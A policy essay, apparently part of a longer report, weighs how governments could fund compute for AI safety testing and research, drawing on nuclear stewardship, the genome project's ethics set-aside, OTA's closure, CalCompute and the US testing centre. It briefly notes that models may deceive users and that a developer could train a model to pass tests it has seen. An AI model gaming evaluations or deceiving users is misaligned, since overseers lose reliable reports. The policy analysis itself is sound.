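A rough estimate can start from the earlier example of fifty hacking tasks, which used a billion tokens and cost $10,000. In a serious official test, evaluators would cover more dangers and try harder to bring out hidden abilities. Suppose each test used 100 times as many tokens and companies submitted 40 models a year, including internal ones.

| | One model | 40 models a year |
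|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 billion | 4 trillion |
| Cost of running the model | $1 million | $40 million |
| H100-hours, at $2 an hour | 500,000 | 20 million |
| H100s running all year | 57 | about 2,300 |

That is about 40% of Isambard-AI. The real need could easily be several times larger or smaller. Companies charge more for tokens than they cost to produce, which makes the estimate too high, but longer tasks would increase the need. Still, $40 million a year is small beside the $790 million that the weapons laboratories had for computing in 2023.

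The tests would also come in bursts. If the law gave testers two weeks per model, one test would occupy about 1,500 chips, and four at once would need about 6,000. A machine with 6,000 chips would stand idle for more than 60% of the year unless someone else used it. Safety researchers could have the idle time, and they would gain more from it than from the testing itself. Official tests could interrupt their work at short notice, but that is tolerable for most experiments if researchers save their progress often.

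None of this computing has to be done on a public machine, though. Amodei would let government agencies "and/or third-party organizations they license" run the tests, and a licensed company would probably rent chips from a cloud provider or use the developer's own. The plan also includes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who can study a model on the developer's own systems. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedding evaluators may be the best arrangement for evaluation, but it creates hardly any demand for a public machine.

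The government still has two good reasons to own some of the hardware. If the developer's servers process the test questions, the developer could see them and train its next model to pass. Some tests for biological or nuclear dangers would also use secret information that an agency will not put on a company's computers. However, companies would worry even more about theft if one government machine held the weights of every leading model.

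Congress could also make AI companies pay towards testing. Drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992 because they wanted the Food and Drug Administration to work faster. An AI company that could not release a model until it had been tested would want a well-equipped tester for the same reason, which would give public compute some rich and persistent defenders. But Congress renews the drug fees every five years after the agency negotiates with the industry, and a tester whose budget depended on such talks might hesitate to fail an important model.

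### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The government is the weapons laboratories' only customer. No private company needs to know whether an American warhead works, and none could legally find out for itself. AI companies, by contrast, routinely test their own models and can give the government the results for free. A minister looking for savings could accept those results instead of paying for independent tests, at least until an accident showed that they were wrong.

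The laboratories also know what they are testing. The stockpile contains a handful of designs, the physics does not change, and scientists can check their simulations against more than a thousand nuclear tests that the country carried out before 1992. AI evaluators face new models every few months and have no comparably large record of disasters to check their tests against. If a tester reports that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, it is hard to know how reliable that finding is. Politicians may not keep paying for assessments that experts dispute, even if the law requires them.

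Secrecy and military backing helped the weapons programme in Congress. Few members know enough to dispute its technical claims, and the committees that oversee it are mostly friendly to defence. Congress also passes a defence policy act nearly every year, which gives the programme's supporters a regular chance to add requirements such as the exascale plan. Stewardship continued even after the Senate rejected the treaty it was meant to support, a permanent ban on nuclear tests, in 1999.

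AI evaluation could gain similar backing if officials treated it as part of national security, which they already do to some extent. But people without a security clearance could not then see the tests or check the results. The weapons programme reduced this problem by paying universities to work on unclassified simulations and letting them use some of its machines. An AI programme could do the same with open-weight models, but if the most worrying behaviour appears in secret models, outsiders would again be studying substitutes.

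Military backing would probably also narrow the range of safety research. Defence officials have more reason to care whether a model can help an enemy break into a power station than to fund slow research on why models deceive people, although those who plan to use AI agents should care about deception too.

### The genome project's ethics money

A reserved share gives research a fixed part of whatever the larger programme receives, so there is no need for a yearly duty. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project's funding for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. When asked about ethics at a press conference, James Watson, the project's first head at the US National Institutes of Health, announced on the spot that 3–5% of the budget would go to this research. The share started at 3% and later rose to 5%, which Congress put into law in 1993. The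 Department of Energy, the project's other sponsor, set aside 3% of its genome money, mainly for education and policy analysis.

The reserved share outlasted the project, which ended in 2003. Congress still requires the genome institute to spend at least 5% of its outside research budget on ELSI, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). In fiscal 2023 that came to $23.53 million, which implies an outside research budget of about $470 million. The share began as an improvised answer to a reporter and has been impressively durable, supporting a field of research for more than 30 years.

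The money has paid for research, training and shared resources in subjects from history to law. The programme also had some effect on policy. Its working group helped draft recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance, and in 1996 Congress barred group health plans from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition. A broader law followed in 2008. It is hard to say how much ELSI contributed to either law, since patients' groups and geneticists also wanted them.

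Contemporaries disagreed about ELSI's influence. Hoke thought decision-makers were listening to it more as its first hard results arrived (*Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*). Benowitz reported that some companies and institutions were setting up their own ethics branches to address policy questions ELSI had left open (*Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*). Paul Billings of Stanford thought ELSI had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena" for genetics.

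The critics' complaint is fair, but they were asking a research fund to do a regulator's job. The working group had no power to make rules. One of its members warned in 1992 that the public might become less vigilant if people misunderstood what ELSI could do. AI has the same problem, because a government could point to its safety fund whenever it was asked why it did not regulate the companies.

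The ELSI Evaluation Committee, which began evaluating the programme in 1996, wanted to separate policy work from research. Its *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recommended a federal advisory committee in the health secretary's office to work out policy on genetics. The health department set up a committee on genetic testing in 1998, replaced it with a broader one in 2002, and closed that one in 2011. The share reserved for research has continued since both committees ended, though no one was required to act on the research findings.

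Dolan, Lee and Cho ask whether a set-aside from the genome institute's budget can support science policy in the public interest. Researchers who depend on that institute have some reason to study how to use genetics well and to avoid asking whether the country should do less of it. Safety researchers funded by a fixed share of a public AI programme would be in much the same position if they concluded that the programme itself was dangerous.

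### Five per cent of the chips

When the government launched the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, it promised the institute priority access to AIRR. On paper, this is better than a reserved percentage. The institute also advertised that it could draw on over £1.5 billion of public compute, but Labour shelved most of the plans for that compute in August 2024. Priority access applies only to machines that exist, so it could not stop ministers from cancelling planned ones.

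Ministers also set this priority and can change it without asking Parliament. It belongs to the government's own institute, so a university team that studies deception has to work with the institute or win computing time in the ordinary way.

The table shows what a 5% share like the genome project's would provide in several current programmes.

| Programme | Total | 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's operations centre, per year | $7 million | $350,000 |
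| Genesis, in the Senate's draft for 2027 | up to $467.8 million | up to $23.4 million |
| Britain's new AIRR machine | £750 million | £37.5 million |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | 272 chips |

The Genesis share would be almost exactly what ELSI received in 2023. The same percentage of NAIRR's budget would not cover the average grant from the AI Safety Fund. Reserving a percentage provides little money when the total budget is small, and the amount falls whenever that budget is cut.

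The 272 chips at Isambard-AI would be enough to retrain a model with 405 billion parameters. But training a pair of such models from scratch, the largest experiment estimated earlier, would take more than eight months on those chips. Researchers would do better with a right to use the entire machine for 18 days a year, which is the same number of chip-hours. A rule that reserves computing time should therefore specify how many chips researchers can use at once, as well as the percentage of time reserved.

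It would also have to define safety. Under the broad definition that counts about a tenth of NAIRR's projects as safety work, a programme could probably meet a 5% target without changing anything. A narrow definition, such as research on loss of control, would change more of what the programme supports but exclude work that later turned out to matter. Someone outside the programme should probably apply the definition, because its managers will be tempted to relabel projects they wanted to fund anyway.

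### Why Congress closed its adviser on technology

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in the early 1970s to explain technical subjects to its members. By 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million and produced about 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Six senators and six representatives oversaw it, half from each party. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, called it widely praised but little known to the public. The office closed in September 1995.

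Republicans had won Congress in 1994 and promised to cut government, including their own staff. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) let them announce the end of an agency, though it saved less than 1% of the legislative budget. Since Congress's support agencies shared that shrinking budget, keeping OTA would have meant cutting one of the others more deeply.

Critics also called OTA's reports slow, expensive and sometimes biased, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. They said that other bodies already did the same work and that OTA served only a narrow group in Congress. The last complaint seems to explain the most. OTA wrote long studies mainly for committees, so an ordinary member might never have asked it for anything. No company made money from it, and its 190 jobs were very unlikely to decide an election. Members of the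 public gained the most from its advice when it spared them a bad policy, but they had no way of knowing that it had.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had impartial oversight, a good reputation and a law behind it, but none of these gave members of Congress much to lose by closing it. Congress ended its funding but never repealed the statute (Graves and Schuman, 2019, *Fact Sheet*). In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to revive it (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025), which is about an eighth of its last full budget after adjusting for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has taken over some of OTA's work, is harder to close because its audits make it useful to far more members.

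### CalCompute, a law waiting for money

California may have created a public body with a statute and no budget, as OTA is today. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law that also provides for CalCompute, a public computing service whose stated purpose is AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The text on Counsel Stack requires a cloud platform that the state fully owns and hosts, with staff to run it and help users, inside the University of California if possible. As written, this is closer to what safety researchers want than NAIRR is.

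The provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. As of May 2026 it had not, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. Without an appropriation, even the 14-member consortium that is supposed to plan CalCompute could not be formed. The law still sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the consortium's report. By July, advocates were seeking private donations to write a report themselves, through the Manifund page *CalCompute framework report research funding*. In August, the California Government Operations Agency's official list of reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still showed nothing filed.

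It is unclear whether the 2026–27 state budget changed any of this. If it did not, California will probably not finish the plan by its deadline, let alone build the computer. The purpose clause would still help a later supporter, who could ask for money without first having to settle what CalCompute is for.

### The American testing centre

The US government has an annually funded body that tests AI models. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

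Its stated purpose has changed along with its name. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists plans for the centre from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first is to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen America's dominance of the market. The centre would also test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats and examine Chinese models. Those tests are important, but the list does not mention deception or loss of control. A centre meant to promote American AI may also be reluctant to announce that a leading American model is unsafe.

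The new purpose has at least attracted money. NIST requested $28.0 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, up from $11.0 million, although funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would fall by 14%. Other figures for the centre's current budget range from $10 million to $15 million. The higher figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that considers even this too little. The centre's British counterpart has a budget about eight times the $10 million figure, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OTA's last full budget would be worth more than $45 million today.

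The requested $28 million would still not cover the mandatory tests, estimated above at $40 million a year, even before salaries. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment until Congress better understood the centre's needs, Roll Call reports. The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within 60 days of enactment, according to House Science Committee (2026). However, OTA closed despite having a statute, so funding would remain the centre's main weakness.

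The centre has problems besides money. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its test reports, and by August Congress was asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

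This could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, since a president protects an office that is useful to him. But the next president may see the centre as his predecessor's office. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the White House has softened a result. The centre has accepted some of the secrecy of the weapons programme but has nothing like that programme's budget or legal duty.

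OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OTA never had such a powerful ally, but OpenAI is also one of the companies the centre tests. If Congress wants the centre to be independent, it could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results, with a delay for details that would help an attacker. These protections would cost almost nothing and would let outsiders notice if a future director stopped testing for dangers that the companies or the White House preferred not to discuss.
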